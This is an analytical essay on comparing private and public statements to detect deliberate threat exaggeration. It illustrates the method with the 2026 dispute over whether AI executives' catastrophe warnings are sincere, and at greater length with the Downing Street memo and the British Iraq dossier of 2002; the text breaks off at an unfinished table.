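# Private versus public statements as evidence of deliberate threat exaggeration

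## What does comparing private and public statements test?

Comparing what people say in private with what they say in public is one way to find out whether they have exaggerated a danger on purpose. Private statements can include anything the speaker did not make for the public, such as an email, a diary entry, the minutes of a meeting, a draft, or a remark behind closed doors. If an official warns the country of a grave threat but tells a colleague the same week that the threat is slight, the contradiction is evidence of bad faith. Political scientists used this approach to study the American and British case for invading Iraq in 2003. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the people who build AI systems also warn that those systems could be catastrophic, and critics say these warnings are insincere.

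The accusation became prominent in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic that week, posted a thread on X accusing the company and its rival OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow the rate at which its models gain capabilities. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed.

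Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the AI industry, attributed the alarm about AI and cybersecurity to products that the industry was about to launch. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale 2026) quotes him calling the worries "made up". In a CBS interview later that month, he said that doom claims from these particular people made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know their motives. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong 2026) reports these remarks and notes how much Nvidia has gained from demand for AI. President Trump, phoning Huang on stage on 14 September, called the whole thing "a hoax" (Scribner 2026, *Trump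 and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Critics outside the chip industry also questioned the companies' motives. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI bring the companies press coverage and impress potential investors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of extinction "highly convenient" for executives who would rather not discuss the harm AI already does.

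Coxon anticipated this two days before Huang's conference remarks, in a post that Bomey quotes. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Amodei had responded in June to critics of "doom marketing", including Huang, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early October Huang had pressed Amodei about the warnings at the White House.

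Private records could settle only part of this dispute. The charges of "hoax" and "ulterior reasons" concern what the warners believe, so an email could be evidence for or against either charge. Private records could not refute Lennard's charge, which Lennard says holds "regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe", because a sincere warning can still be convenient. Huang also told the All-In audience that predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science", a claim that can only be tested with evidence about AI.

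A financial motive also doesn't show that someone is exaggerating deliberately, because people often sincerely believe what is profitable for them to believe. Lennard notes that AI stocks had fallen during that same week of warnings, which counts against the idea that doom is a sales pitch, although a few days of share prices prove little either way. Huang has a financial motive too, since Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows without restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" and was also, in Gordon's view, a genuine optimist about technology.

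### Threat inflation

Scholars of international security call the thing at issue threat inflation. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, wanted to explain how the Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Iraq was an extreme and immediate threat, when the information needed to debunk nearly all its claims was available before the war. Every assessment of a threat involves some ambiguity, and a prudent government may lean towards the dark end of it. Kaufmann speaks of inflation, as opposed to ordinary caution, where at least one of four things is true:

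1. The claim goes beyond the range that disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
2. The speaker consistently asserts the worst case on factual questions that have little logical connection with one another. Disinterested analysis would seldom come out that way.
3. The speaker applies a double standard to intelligence, in a way that favours worst-case assessments.
4. The reasoning is circular. Bush officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

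Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence warrants, whether or not anyone does so on purpose. A critic can therefore check for it without knowing the speaker's state of mind. Deliberate exaggeration is narrower and needs separate evidence that the speaker knew or suspected that the claim went beyond what they believed or what their evidence showed. Kaufmann thought the Iraq case was deliberate, because top officials chose intelligence assessments for their political usefulness rather than their credibility.

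These criteria apply only partly to AI. A reader could compare the speeches on Iraq with an American intelligence estimate of October 2002, which had concluded that Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction. In the AI dispute of 2026, opinions ranged from Huang's "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 to Coxon's fear that everyone might be dead by then, and several of the most vocal people on each side had money at stake. It is hard to say who the disinterested experts are. The test for a pattern of worst cases is also weaker for AI. Amodei warns about mass job losses as well as catastrophe, and Huang has called both ideas nonsense, but the two are related, because anyone who expects AI to become extremely capable within a few years has a reason to worry about both.

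### Four explanations of a claim that proves too strong

When a warning turns out to have been too strong, the people who gave it may simply have been wrong. Huang's remark to CBS skips this possibility, going straight from "this makes no sense" to "they have ulterior reasons". There are at least four possible explanations for such a warning, and the argument over Iraq includes an example of each.

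The speaker may have sincerely believed the claim and had good evidence for it. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, has always said that his government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons reported the intelligence accurately, but the intelligence was wrong. If he is right, there was no threat inflation, because the claim matched the evidence available when he made it.

The speaker may have made an honest error by believing a claim that the evidence did not support. *Report X Marks the Spot* (Herring and Robinson, 2014), a study of that dossier, cites scholars who blame "groupthink", in which members of a group share a bias and read the intelligence to fit it. The error may also come from self-deception, since someone whose career depends on a danger being real may come to believe in it sincerely.

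A third possibility is that the speaker sincerely believes the danger is real but tells the public only what supports that belief. An unnamed Bush official, whom Kaufmann quotes, described almost exactly this to ABC News, saying "We were not lying" and that it was "just a matter of emphasis".

The speaker may also have lied. According to Herring and Robinson, the political scientist John Mearsheimer holds that the Bush administration lied when it said it knew for certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials could have believed that Iraq had them and still have lied about how sure they were, which is one reason why it isn't enough to ask whether they believed in the weapons.

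Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the private record.

| Explanation | What the speaker's private record should contain |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief on good evidence | The same claim, held with the same confidence, and evidence that supports it |
| Honest error | The same claim, held with the same confidence, and evidence that does not support it |
| One-sided presentation | The same conclusion, together with doubts or contrary evidence that the public never heard |
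| Lying | Denial or doubt of the very thing the speaker told the public |

Comparing private and public statements does little to distinguish a well-supported claim from an honest mistake, because in both cases the speaker says the same thing in private and in public. Telling those two apart requires assessing the evidence itself. The comparison is much better at detecting lies and one-sided presentation, where the private record contains something the speaker kept from the audience. One-sided presentation is the hardest case to judge. Advocates normally leave out objections they think are weak, but an advocate who knows the audience will come away more certain than the evidence allows is deliberately exaggerating, even if every statement is true.

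### Three forms of deception

Herring and Robinson distinguish persuasion from deception. A government or a company can plan a campaign, test its wording and choose its timing and still be honest, so a private memo about media strategy does not by itself show that anyone deceived the public. Persuasion becomes deceptive, on their account, in one of three ways. A hypothetical engineer who wants a town to pay for repairs to its dam can illustrate them.

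- Lying is saying something that one "knows or suspects to be untrue", with the aim of misleading. The engineer expects the dam to hold for decades and tells the council that it will fail this winter.
- Omission is withholding information in order to make a view more persuasive. The engineer describes the two inspections that found cracks and keeps quiet about the eight that found none.
- Distortion is framing a statement in a deliberately misleading way. The engineer announces that the risk of collapse has doubled, when it has gone from one in a million to two in a million.

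Because the definition includes the words "or suspects", a liar need not be sure that the statement is false. If the engineer had written to a friend, "I doubt it will go this winter", and then told the council flatly that it would, that would be a lie, provided the engineer intended to mislead. Investigators reading private emails therefore don't need to find a confession, because private doubt followed by public certainty can be enough. The exact wording of the public statement also matters. A researcher who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten would be saying something they suspect is untrue if they said in public that AI *will* kill everyone, but not if they said that it *could*.

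Herring and Robinson expect outright lies to be the exception, because officials know that being exposed as liars would do them serious harm and so have every reason to mislead in other ways. Investigators should therefore look less for a private sentence that contradicts a public one and more for omissions like the eight missing inspections.

Their definitions all depend on intention, but omissions, distortions and falsehoods can also result from accident, misperception or self-deception. Herring and Robinson therefore ask first whether a statement was misleading, and only then whether someone meant it to be. They complain that earlier writers jumped from the first question to the second. Mearsheimer, writing on Washington, and Andrew Doig and Mark Phythian, writing on London, all compared public certainty with private uncertainty, yet Mearsheimer concluded that there had been lying, while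 Doig and Phythian concluded that there had been knowing exaggeration. Herring and Robinson find it unclear how those two verdicts differ. Their complaint about the jump seems fair, because a reader has to infer intention from the difference between two statements, and that inference can be well or poorly supported.

### What makes two statements comparable

The inference requires a private and a public statement about the same claim. A gap here means a difference between two such statements made by the same speaker at about the same time. The gap is an overstatement if the public statement is more alarming, and an understatement if the private one is, since the speaker has then played down the danger in public.

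The rule about the speaker is easy to break when the speaker is an institution. A company may have thousands of employees, and a sceptical message from one engineer does not show that the chief executive's warning was insincere. Coxon's statement about what "the people building AI" believe is weak evidence of sincerity for the same reason, since he was describing colleagues, and some of them may disagree with him. Minutes are also less direct evidence because one person writes down what another said. The Downing Street memo, a British official's note of a meeting in July 2002, is only second-hand evidence of American intentions.

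The dates of statements matter because people change their minds, sometimes for good reasons. In February 2001 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, was confident that the United States could keep Iraq contained. Two years later he told the UN Security Council that leaving Hussein with weapons of mass destruction was "not an option, not in a post–September 11th world". Kaufmann reports both remarks, which were public. They plainly conflict, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them, and Powell cited those attacks as his reason. Even if that was a poor reason, the earlier remark does not show that he disbelieved the later one when he made it. AI systems change within months, so old statements about AI lose value as evidence even faster, and emails from OpenAI's first years are weak evidence of what its leaders believe in 2026.

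Most mistakes, though, come from treating several claims as one. "AI is dangerous" combines at least four questions: whether a danger exists, how probable it is, how soon it would come, and what anyone should do about it. People can agree on one and disagree on another. For example, two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten may disagree about whether to slow down, because one of them thinks a slowdown would give the lead to someone worse.

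Huang advised AI companies to stop or slow down "if they feel that their company is out of control", and later told CBS that there was no chance of the world ending by 2030. In *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, Dina (2026) presented this as a hardening of his position. His position may have hardened, but the two statements are compatible. The advice applies only to a company that has lost control, while the 0% is the probability of one outcome by a set date. A factory owner who is certain that the plant will not explode would still tell a manager who had lost track of the valves to shut the line down. Both of Huang's remarks were also public, so they could not show a gap between his private and public statements. Evidence of that gap would be something like a private message from the week of the CBS interview in which he put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 well above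 zero.

A gap that meets all these conditions is still evidence about the speaker's sincerity, not about the danger. Nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the invasion, and that would have been so whether or not Blair was sincere. Similarly, Huang could be right that predictions of AI danger have no basis in science even if an executive's diary matched their public warnings word for word. A diary that mocked the warnings would show that the executive was insincere, but it would not settle what the company's models might do.

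## What does the Downing Street memo show about deliberate exaggeration?

The best-known private record in the argument over Iraq is the minutes of a meeting on Iraq that Tony Blair held with his senior ministers and his military and intelligence chiefs on 23 July 2002, eight months before the invasion. Matthew Rycroft, a private secretary who handled foreign affairs for Blair, wrote the minutes. Rycroft's *The Secret Downing Street Memo* (2002) is marked "Secret and strictly personal - UK eyes only", and Rycroft asked that nobody make further copies. Someone leaked it to the journalist Michael Smith, and the Sunday Times published it on 1 May 2005, four days before a British general election.

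Most of the Downing Street memo concerns war plans, international law and how to handle the United Nations. It is famous for a seven-sentence summary of what Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, reported about his recent talks in Washington. He reported that military action was "now seen as inevitable" and that Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein by force, "justified by the conjunction of terrorism and WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). The next sentence is the famous one, "But the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Danner's *The Secret Way to War* reprints the full text.

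If Dearlove meant that American officials were falsifying intelligence, he was accusing them of lying about the threat. But he was describing other people's conduct, and several people relayed his description before the public read it.

### How the sentence reached the public

The chain begins with Dearlove's conversations with American officials. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation chaired by Sir John Chilcot, found that he met Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, on 19 July. He met CIA director George Tenet the next day, according to Common Dreams (2009). He also had what he later called "quite contentious and difficult conversations" with Scooter Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff.

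The inquiry's summary of his report on the Rice meeting does not suggest that anyone admitted to doctoring evidence. He reported that the Americans saw growing evidence that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons and had links to terrorists. They had no doubt that weapons development was continuing, and they thought grounds for war already existed. The Americans therefore made much the same case in private that they later made in public, as one would expect if they believed it. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because they were talking to an ally whose help they wanted. David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, told Blair that the administration was "convincing itself" that it had strong strategic reasons and a historical duty to act.

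Dearlove then had to compress these conversations for the meeting. Manning had suggested that Blair ask him for a "brief account", since there was a lot to get through. The surviving version doesn't show which Americans Dearlove had in mind, which reports they were misusing, or how much of this he had heard from them rather than concluded for himself.

Rycroft's minutes were a further summary, and his sentence does not identify who was doing the fixing. Others in the room recorded Dearlove's remarks differently. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, noted in his diary only Dearlove's "strong feeling that the US had pretty much made up their minds". When the inquiry questioned Dearlove in 2010 about a handwritten note that Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had made during the meeting, Dearlove accepted that he might well have used the word "fitted". The wording of the minutes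 is therefore disputed. Dearlove had asked for an amendment, but Rycroft checked his notes, discussed the matter with others who had been present, and took no further action.

Minutes can also leave it unclear who said what. Rycroft's first conclusion was that Britain should assume it would take part in any military action. He told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that he was "pretty sure" this was Blair's own summing-up but could not say so "hand on heart", because he had not written that the prime minister concluded it. The same hearing showed how few other records survive. Officials had counted more than thirty phone calls between Blair and his foreign secretary, Jack Straw, but could find a record of only one. Rycroft estimated that he wrote 50 to 100 emails a day, and few of them had reached the inquiry's files, so any email that qualified Dearlove's remark could easily be missing.

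The leak probably changed little. Smith retyped some documents and returned the originals to protect his source, which raised doubts about authenticity. But The Christian Science Monitor's *What the 'Downing Street' memos show* pointed out that neither government challenged the papers. The inquiry later quoted the minutes at length.

Rycroft paraphrased Dearlove in the past tense, but the sentence changed after publication. Smith prints it on his website as a direct quotation from Dearlove in the present tense: "The intelligence and facts are being fixed around the policy." ZNetwork's *Intelligence and facts are being fixed around the policy* does the same. Much of the later argument was about the precise meaning of "fixed", a word that Dearlove may never have used.

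### What "fixed around the policy" could mean

On the harshest reading, American officials were altering or inventing intelligence. They may instead have been selecting the reports that favoured war and ignoring the rest. Or they may simply have believed the intelligence and used it to build a public case for a decision they had already made.

Robin Niblett, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, defended something like the mildest reading. In remarks that Cole (2005) discussed in *The Downing Street Memo and “Fixing Around”*, he said Americans could easily misunderstand "fixed around" because it means "bolted on" in British English. Rycroft did use "fixed" innocently elsewhere, in an email about an appointment "fixed for 0800", but British people also speak of fixing a match, meaning rigging it. Critics of Niblett's reading noted that the sentence begins with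 "But", which would be an odd way to introduce a neutral remark about organising evidence. They seem right that Dearlove was complaining about something, though not necessarily about forgery.

Dearlove's own explanations suggest that he meant selective use of intelligence. In a 2007 memoir, Tenet wrote that Dearlove claimed to have been misquoted. According to the passage the inquiry reproduces, Dearlove thought the people around Cheney were "playing fast and loose with the evidence". He objected to the "undisciplined manner" in which they used intelligence, but did not mean that they had tampered with it. In 2010 he told the inquiry in private that the remark really referred to attempts "to join up terrorism and Iraq", with which he "radically disagreed". MI6's reporting suggested that contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda had come to nothing, and he had argued about this with Libby.

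These explanations came years later, from two intelligence chiefs with an obvious interest in denying that anyone had forged intelligence. However, in the extract quoted by This Modern World, Tenet wrote that Dearlove had objected to "fixed" when he reviewed the draft. If so, he objected well before the leak and was not trying to limit the damage from it. Tenet also wrote that Dearlove "corrected" the document, which is misleading at best, since the word stayed in.

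Rycroft told the inquiry he had understood Dearlove to be making a milder point, that intelligence would become part of the public justification for America's known policy of regime change. That is compatible with selective use of intelligence, because officials who build a public case around a decision have a reason to choose evidence that suits it. The journalist Fred Kaplan argued in 2005 that, on any reading, the administration was letting policy shape intelligence, when it should have been the other way round.

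Selective use of intelligence fits the evidence best. It matches "fast and loose" and "fitted", and it would explain why the complaint comes immediately after a mention of terrorism. This would be deliberate exaggeration if the officials knew or suspected that the reports they ignored undermined their claims, but Dearlove's word "undisciplined" could also describe carelessness or wishful thinking. And if he was talking about Iraq's supposed links to terrorists, his most quoted sentence isn't evidence of whether American officials believed that Iraq had the weapons.

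A reporter asked Bush and Blair about the sentence at the White House on 7 June 2005. Blair replied that "the facts were not being fixed in any shape or form at all". Bush did not address whether intelligence had been fixed, but he denied that he had already decided to use force, saying "There's nothing farther from the truth". He also hinted that someone had leaked the memo to hurt Blair's election campaign. Eleven years later, on the day the Iraq Inquiry reported, Blair said that he "did not mislead this country" and had acted "in good faith", according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Transcript* (2016).

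These denials are weak evidence, because both men had reason to make them whether or not they were true. Bush's denial is also hard to reconcile with Dearlove's report that an American had told him the decision had "already been taken" and that the only question was how and when.

### What the people in the room believed

Straw's remarks elsewhere in the minutes are better evidence about private beliefs. He said that Bush seemed to have made up his mind, but that "the case was thin". He added that Iraq was not threatening its neighbours and had less WMD capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. This is some evidence of exaggeration, because it shows that a senior minister privately doubted that Iraq was an exceptional threat.

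Other papers from the same week record similar doubts. According to the inquiry, Straw told his American counterpart, Colin Powell, on 26 July that "objectively" the case against Iraq was only the third or fourth strongest. In a handwritten note to Blair, he also raised the argument that deterrence and containment had worked so far and asked why they would not continue to work. The day before the meeting, the private office of the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, had told him that most of his key advisers thought Saddam was "being contained" and saw "no objective justification" for a pre-emptive attack then or in the immediate future.

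The minutes also contain evidence that officials sincerely believed Iraq had WMD. Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, said military planners were still asking "what were the consequences, if Saddam used WMD on day one". Manning added that Saddam could use the weapons on Kuwait, and Hoon added Israel. The minutes do not show anyone objecting that Iraq might have none. People who knew the weapons were invented would have had no reason to worry about them in a secret meeting about the risks of war, as Kaplan pointed out in 2005 in response to those who called the memo proof of fabrication.

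This evidence has limits too, since soldiers plan for dangers that they consider merely possible. The next day Manning told Blair that Britain had "only a hazy idea" of how Saddam could retaliate, and that Boyce could not say whether troops should expect to face chemical or biological weapons. Manning asked John Scarlett, chairman of the committee that assessed intelligence for ministers, whether Iraq had chemical and biological agents and, if so, whether it could put them into weapons and deliver them by missile or aircraft. He thought the Americans "alarmingly complacent" if they believed that Saddam would use such weapons only as a last resort, because an invasion would put him in that position from the first day. His minute suggests that he took the weapons seriously but knew that the evidence was poor.

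Straw's remark can support both the conclusion that he believed Iraq had some capability and the conclusion that he did not think the threat was exceptional, because he ranked Iraq's capability below Libya's. According to Campbell's diary, Straw told the meeting that Saddam had no nuclear weapons but did have "some offensive WMD capability".

Whether the memo is evidence of exaggeration depends on which claim a speaker later made in public. Someone who attended this meeting and later said "I believe Iraq has chemical or biological weapons" would have been saying what most people there apparently believed. Someone who said there was no doubt about it would have gone further than Manning's questions justified. Straw would have had to contradict himself to present Iraq as a more urgent case than North Korea or Iran. The British were also privately sceptical about Iraq's links with terrorism.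 Manning told Blair that the British view of the links between Iraq, terrorism and WMD development differed from Rice's and was "not proven at best". Dearlove later said that he did not think Blair had ever accepted the link between Iraq and terrorism.

Blair was more committed to war than Straw. Campbell quotes him telling the meeting, "It's worse than you think, I actually believe in doing this." That is strong evidence that he sincerely supported the policy, but it doesn't show how dangerous he thought Iraq was. In a note to Bush on 28 July, he called Saddam "a potential threat" who "could be contained", though he thought containment was always risky. He also gave other reasons for removing Saddam, including the regime's brutality. Blair wrote on Straw's letter of doubts that he entirely agreed with it, but that "it's right to do it".

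Blair's staff were already planning how to persuade the public. Jonathan Powell, his chief of staff, advised on 19 July that the legal basis for action had to rest on WMD "rather than terrorism or regime change", and called for a "Rolls Royce information campaign". Blair agreed entirely. This planning was not deceptive in itself, as Herring and Robinson's distinction between persuasion and deception implies. But it helps explain how weapons could come to dominate the public case when Blair's private reasons were broader.

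A Foreign Office letter gives more reason to suspect deliberate exaggeration. On 26 July, Straw's principal private secretary told Downing Street that the department was considering how to convince other governments that Saddam was "a clear and present danger". On the same day, Straw told Powell that Iraq "was not in a top priority category of its own". It is hard to see how officials could have made the first claim persuasively while giving full weight to the second. But the letter described a plan and came from Straw's office, so it is not a public overstatement by Straw himself.

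Blair's public remarks that week were not especially alarming. On 25 July he repeated that Iraq's WMD were an issue and said that he would publish the evidence when he judged the moment right. He was less open about the prospect of war. On 24 July he told Parliament that "we have not yet got to the stage of military action", and four days later his note to Bush opened with "I will be with you, whatever." Even this contrast is not clear proof of bad faith, because the inquiry found that the 23 July meeting had taken no firm decisions, and the note went on to list difficulties and changes needed to win support. The contrast also concerns Blair's intentions rather than the danger from Iraq.

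The most alarming claims about the weapons came after Blair's meeting. Cheney declared on 26 August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had them, but he did not attend the meeting, so the minutes do not record his private beliefs. The British government presented its own case in a dossier that September.

### How the press and commentators used the memo

British newspapers covered the leak heavily in the last days of the election campaign, but most American media ignored it for weeks. On 12 May Danner wrote that no American newspaper had yet published the text. The Democratic congressman John Conyers and 89 colleagues wrote to Bush demanding an explanation, and by mid-June more than half a million people had signed a similar letter. The Minneapolis Star Tribune cited the memo in an editorial accusing Bush and those around him of lying.

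Some critics saw the memo as a "smoking gun" because they thought it proved that the administration had only pretended war was avoidable and had knowingly corrupted intelligence. Other readers, described in The Christian Science Monitor, found it vague and unsurprising. Rycroft had not written that Bush or any other American official considered war inevitable, nor had he explained which intelligence was being fixed around which policy. The press at the time was also full of predictions of war.

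Danner made the more careful case against Bush, arguing that the memo confirmed for the first time that Bush had chosen war by July 2002, although he told Americans that October that he hoped force would "not become necessary". The sceptics were right that the minutes alone were weak evidence for this. Documents the inquiry later published strengthen Danner's argument, because Dearlove's written report describes an American telling him directly that the decision had been made. They give much less support to the charge that anyone corrupted intelligence, and Dearlove's explanations support only a narrower accusation.

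The Carnegie Endowment's *The Media and the Downing Street Memos* (2005) was cautious about that charge. It argued that the sentence about fixing, "if true", would explain why American assessments of Iraq became so much more certain and specific in 2002. The Intercept's *Chilcot Report Tony Blair Told George W Bush If We Win Quickly* (2016) was less careful. Even after Dearlove had given his account, it presented the memo as a record of him telling ministers that Washington was being "consciously deceptive". Rycroft's sentence does not go that far, because it does not indicate what the Americans themselves believed. In *Tenet Explains*, Plumer mocked the suggestion that Tenet's version cleared anyone, since in that version Dearlove had meant that Cheney's office was playing fast and loose with the evidence.

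Smith thought reporters had concentrated on the wrong document. To him, the most important leak was a Cabinet Office briefing paper for the same meeting, which stated that Blair had told Bush in April 2002 that Britain would support military action for regime change. Blair had attached conditions, among them that the options for dealing with Iraq's weapons through UN inspectors be exhausted first. Like Danner's argument, that paper is mainly evidence about when the two leaders committed to war.

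## How can drafts and emails show that an overstatement was intended?

Dearlove was describing what other people did with their intelligence. The record of how the British government handled its own is much fuller. On 24 September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, and many of the drafts, emails and memos behind it have since become public through freedom-of-information requests and the judge Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Hutton published four drafts from that September alone. These papers show when a claim became stronger, who was involved and what reasons they gave at the time.

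### Why the same gap produces different verdicts

Doig and Phythian inferred knowing exaggeration from a gap between public certainty and private uncertainty, and Mearsheimer inferred lying from the same kind of gap. Both inferences are possible because a confident statement usually makes two claims, that something is true and that the speaker knows it. Suppose a minister has read that Iraq is probably making nerve gas, and tells Parliament, "We know that Iraq is making nerve gas." The minister may sincerely believe that Iraq is making it but have good reason to think that the government doesn't *know* it. Mearsheimer's charge of lying is about the claim to know. Someone who takes the sentence to be mainly about Iraq will call it an exaggeration of a sincere belief.

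Either verdict also assumes that the minister had read the cautious version and had learned nothing new since. The gap between that version and the public statement cannot establish this, because it would be the same if an aide had deleted "probably" without telling the minister, or if a convincing new report had arrived the night before.

Herring and Robinson therefore used process tracing, reconstructing step by step how people produced a statement, to find out who changed what, when and why. They present this as showing what happened "rather than merely inferring it". That is a little too strong, because one still has to infer intention from the documents, but the inference is better supported. If drafters strengthen a claim because they have better evidence, specialists should mostly agree with them, and the government's secret assessments should become firmer too. If they strengthen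 it to win an argument, one would expect complaints that the case looks weak, objections from specialists, and unchanged secret assessments.

### From four countries to one

The dossier began in February 2002 as a public paper on weapons programmes in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Iraq, but Iraq did not stand out among the four. On 11 March Straw commented that the paper had to show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" and did not quite do so yet. His comment is in the UK government's *WMD Programmes of Concern*, a collection of released documents.

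Four days later Scarlett, as chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), sent Manning a new draft. He suggested that Manning consider whether a paper on Iraq alone would have more impact. It would have the benefit, he wrote, of "obscuring the fact that in terms of WMD, Iraq is not that exceptional". Herring and Robinson call this an explicit proposal to deceive by omission, which is understandable because Scarlett listed concealing a relevant fact as an advantage.

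However, they leave out his next sentence, which warned that an Iraq-only paper "would diminish the impact" on the wider problem of weapons proliferation. Scarlett gave Manning a reason for the plan and a reason against it, and recommended neither course. The omitted sentence makes him look less like an advocate of the plan, but it does not make the benefit he listed any more innocent. The draft he sent was also more cautious in at least one place. According to an earlier version, Iraq appeared to have succeeded in copying Scud missile technology, and the Iraq Inquiry notes that the wording in the new one was "may have succeeded".

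Officials then dropped the other three countries. But when Campbell raised the idea with Scarlett on 19 March, he gave a different reason. With public debate so focused on Iraq, he wrote, they might be "trying to do too much by looking at Iran and North Korea too". This may have been a more presentable version of Scarlett's reason, or Scarlett's reason may have played no part. The documents show that someone thought of hiding the comparison and that officials then removed it from the paper, but not that the idea led to the removal.

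In a note on 17 March, Blair wrote that "the immediate WMD problems don't seem obviously worse than 3 years ago". Herring and Robinson treat this as recognition that the intelligence was weak. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* gives more of the note. Blair went on to write that "we have to re-order our story and message", and that the message should increasingly be about the nature of Saddam's regime. He was therefore proposing to rely less on the weapons, not to exaggerate them. He also doubted only that the problem had got worse, and he could have doubted that while being certain that Iraq had weapons. The note is evidence against him only when compared with his statement to Parliament in September that Iraq's weapons programme was "active, detailed and growing".

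Peter Ricketts, the Foreign Office's political director, privately made a similar point on 22 March. He thought Iraq's programmes were "extremely worrying" but had not, as far as anyone knew, "been stepped up". In the part of his minute that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, he warned that claiming otherwise in public would make people more sceptical, and he was relieved that the government had postponed publication.

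Tim Dowse, who ran the Foreign Office's work on non-proliferation, wrote the most incriminating sentence of that spring. For years Britain had quoted figures for the chemicals that Iraq could have used to make weapons and had never accounted for. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) had now lowered its estimates. Dowse first wanted to know whether the new figures were more reliable than the old ones. He wondered whether the government, if it had to change its public line, might "finesse the presentational difficulty by changing the terms" and describe how many warheads or rockets the chemicals would fill, instead of giving the amount in tonnes. He wrote that this "would not in the end hoodwink a real expert", but that a layman would find it impossible to work out that the estimate had fallen.

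That passage is hard to read innocently. Dowse knew that the figure had gone down and wanted wording that would keep ordinary readers from noticing. But nobody used his idea in the dossier, so anyone who quoted his letter as proof that the dossier was deceptive would be drawing a false conclusion from a genuine document.

Herring and Robinson wrongly date Dowse's letter to 15 March, the same day as Scarlett's minute, which makes it look as if two officials proposed deceptions within hours of each other. The released copy is dated 25 March. By then the government had already put off publication, and Dowse was answering a specific request from Ricketts to sort out the conflicting figures.

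### The September rewrite

Blair announced on 3 September that he would publish the dossier after all. The next day John Williams, the Foreign Office's head of communications, warned colleagues that there was "no 'killer fact'" proving that Saddam had to be dealt with now. Campbell put Scarlett in charge of the text and told him on 9 September that the intelligence agencies should be "100% happy" with everything in it.

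When Scarlett circulated a new draft on 10 September, some of Blair's press staff criticised it by email. One called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted to lead readers to the conclusion by piling up facts. Another thought "we're in a lot of trouble with this as it stands now". The emails show what the press staff thought, but they matter to the dossier only if they influenced whoever was drafting it. Scarlett told Hutton that he had not seen them at the time, although he recognised that people had made some of the main points at a meeting on 11 September. He remembered Campbell asking for more detail and less rhetoric. Campbell's diary partly supports this, because on 13 September he was worried that the dossier would rely "too much on assertion".

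On 11 September an official passed on a last call for material, explaining that Downing Street wanted the strongest text it could get "within the bounds of the available intelligence". An honest drafter could accept that instruction, since it limited the text to what the intelligence supported. Blair later told Hutton that he had wanted the "best case", provided the agencies were satisfied that it didn't give any piece of intelligence too much weight.

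Scarlett received more troubling advice the same day from Desmond Bowen, a senior Cabinet Office official. Bowen told him that he would have to decide how far to hedge his judgements with phrases such as "it is almost certain". Bowen accepted that hedges could make the document look more like a proper assessment, but said Scarlett should weigh that against how opponents of action would use them. They would "add up the number of judgments on which we do not have absolute clarity".

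Bowen advised removing hedges because readers would notice the doubt and draw conclusions from it, not for the usual reason that the doubt had gone. His minute is therefore better evidence of an intention to mislead than a general request for a stronger document would be. But it was only advice, and he left the decision to Scarlett. Only the drafts can show what happened to the hedges.

### What changed after Report X

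Also on 11 September, MI6 circulated a report from a new, untested source. Brian Jones, who led the DIS experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, later named it Report X. Its details were still secret when Herring and Robinson wrote in 2014, and they thought it was mostly a promise of evidence to come. The Iraq Inquiry's later description shows that it was more specific than they thought. The report attributed its information to a senior official with a background in Iraq's chemical weapons programme. According to this official, the regime had demanded faster production, senior staff were working seven days a week, and there were new facilities throughout the country.

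MI6 did not make clear to readers that it had no direct contact with this official. Dearlove told Scarlett by telephone that the service was "on the edge of" a breakthrough and expected more in three or four weeks. He briefed Blair on 12 September, and later said he had warned that the source was unproven. Campbell, however, wrote in his diary that MI6 was sure "this stuff was real" and that Dearlove agreed at the meeting that they could use some of it "through assertion". The phrase probably meant that the drafters could state a firmer conclusion without revealing the report.

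Dearlove insisted to the inquiry that he had forbidden any use of the report in the dossier. But Scarlett told Hutton that the report was "underpinning the judgement" about chemical agents, and the inquiry found that he and his deputy, Julian Miller, had relied on it. The wording on production changed as follows.

| Date (2002) | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
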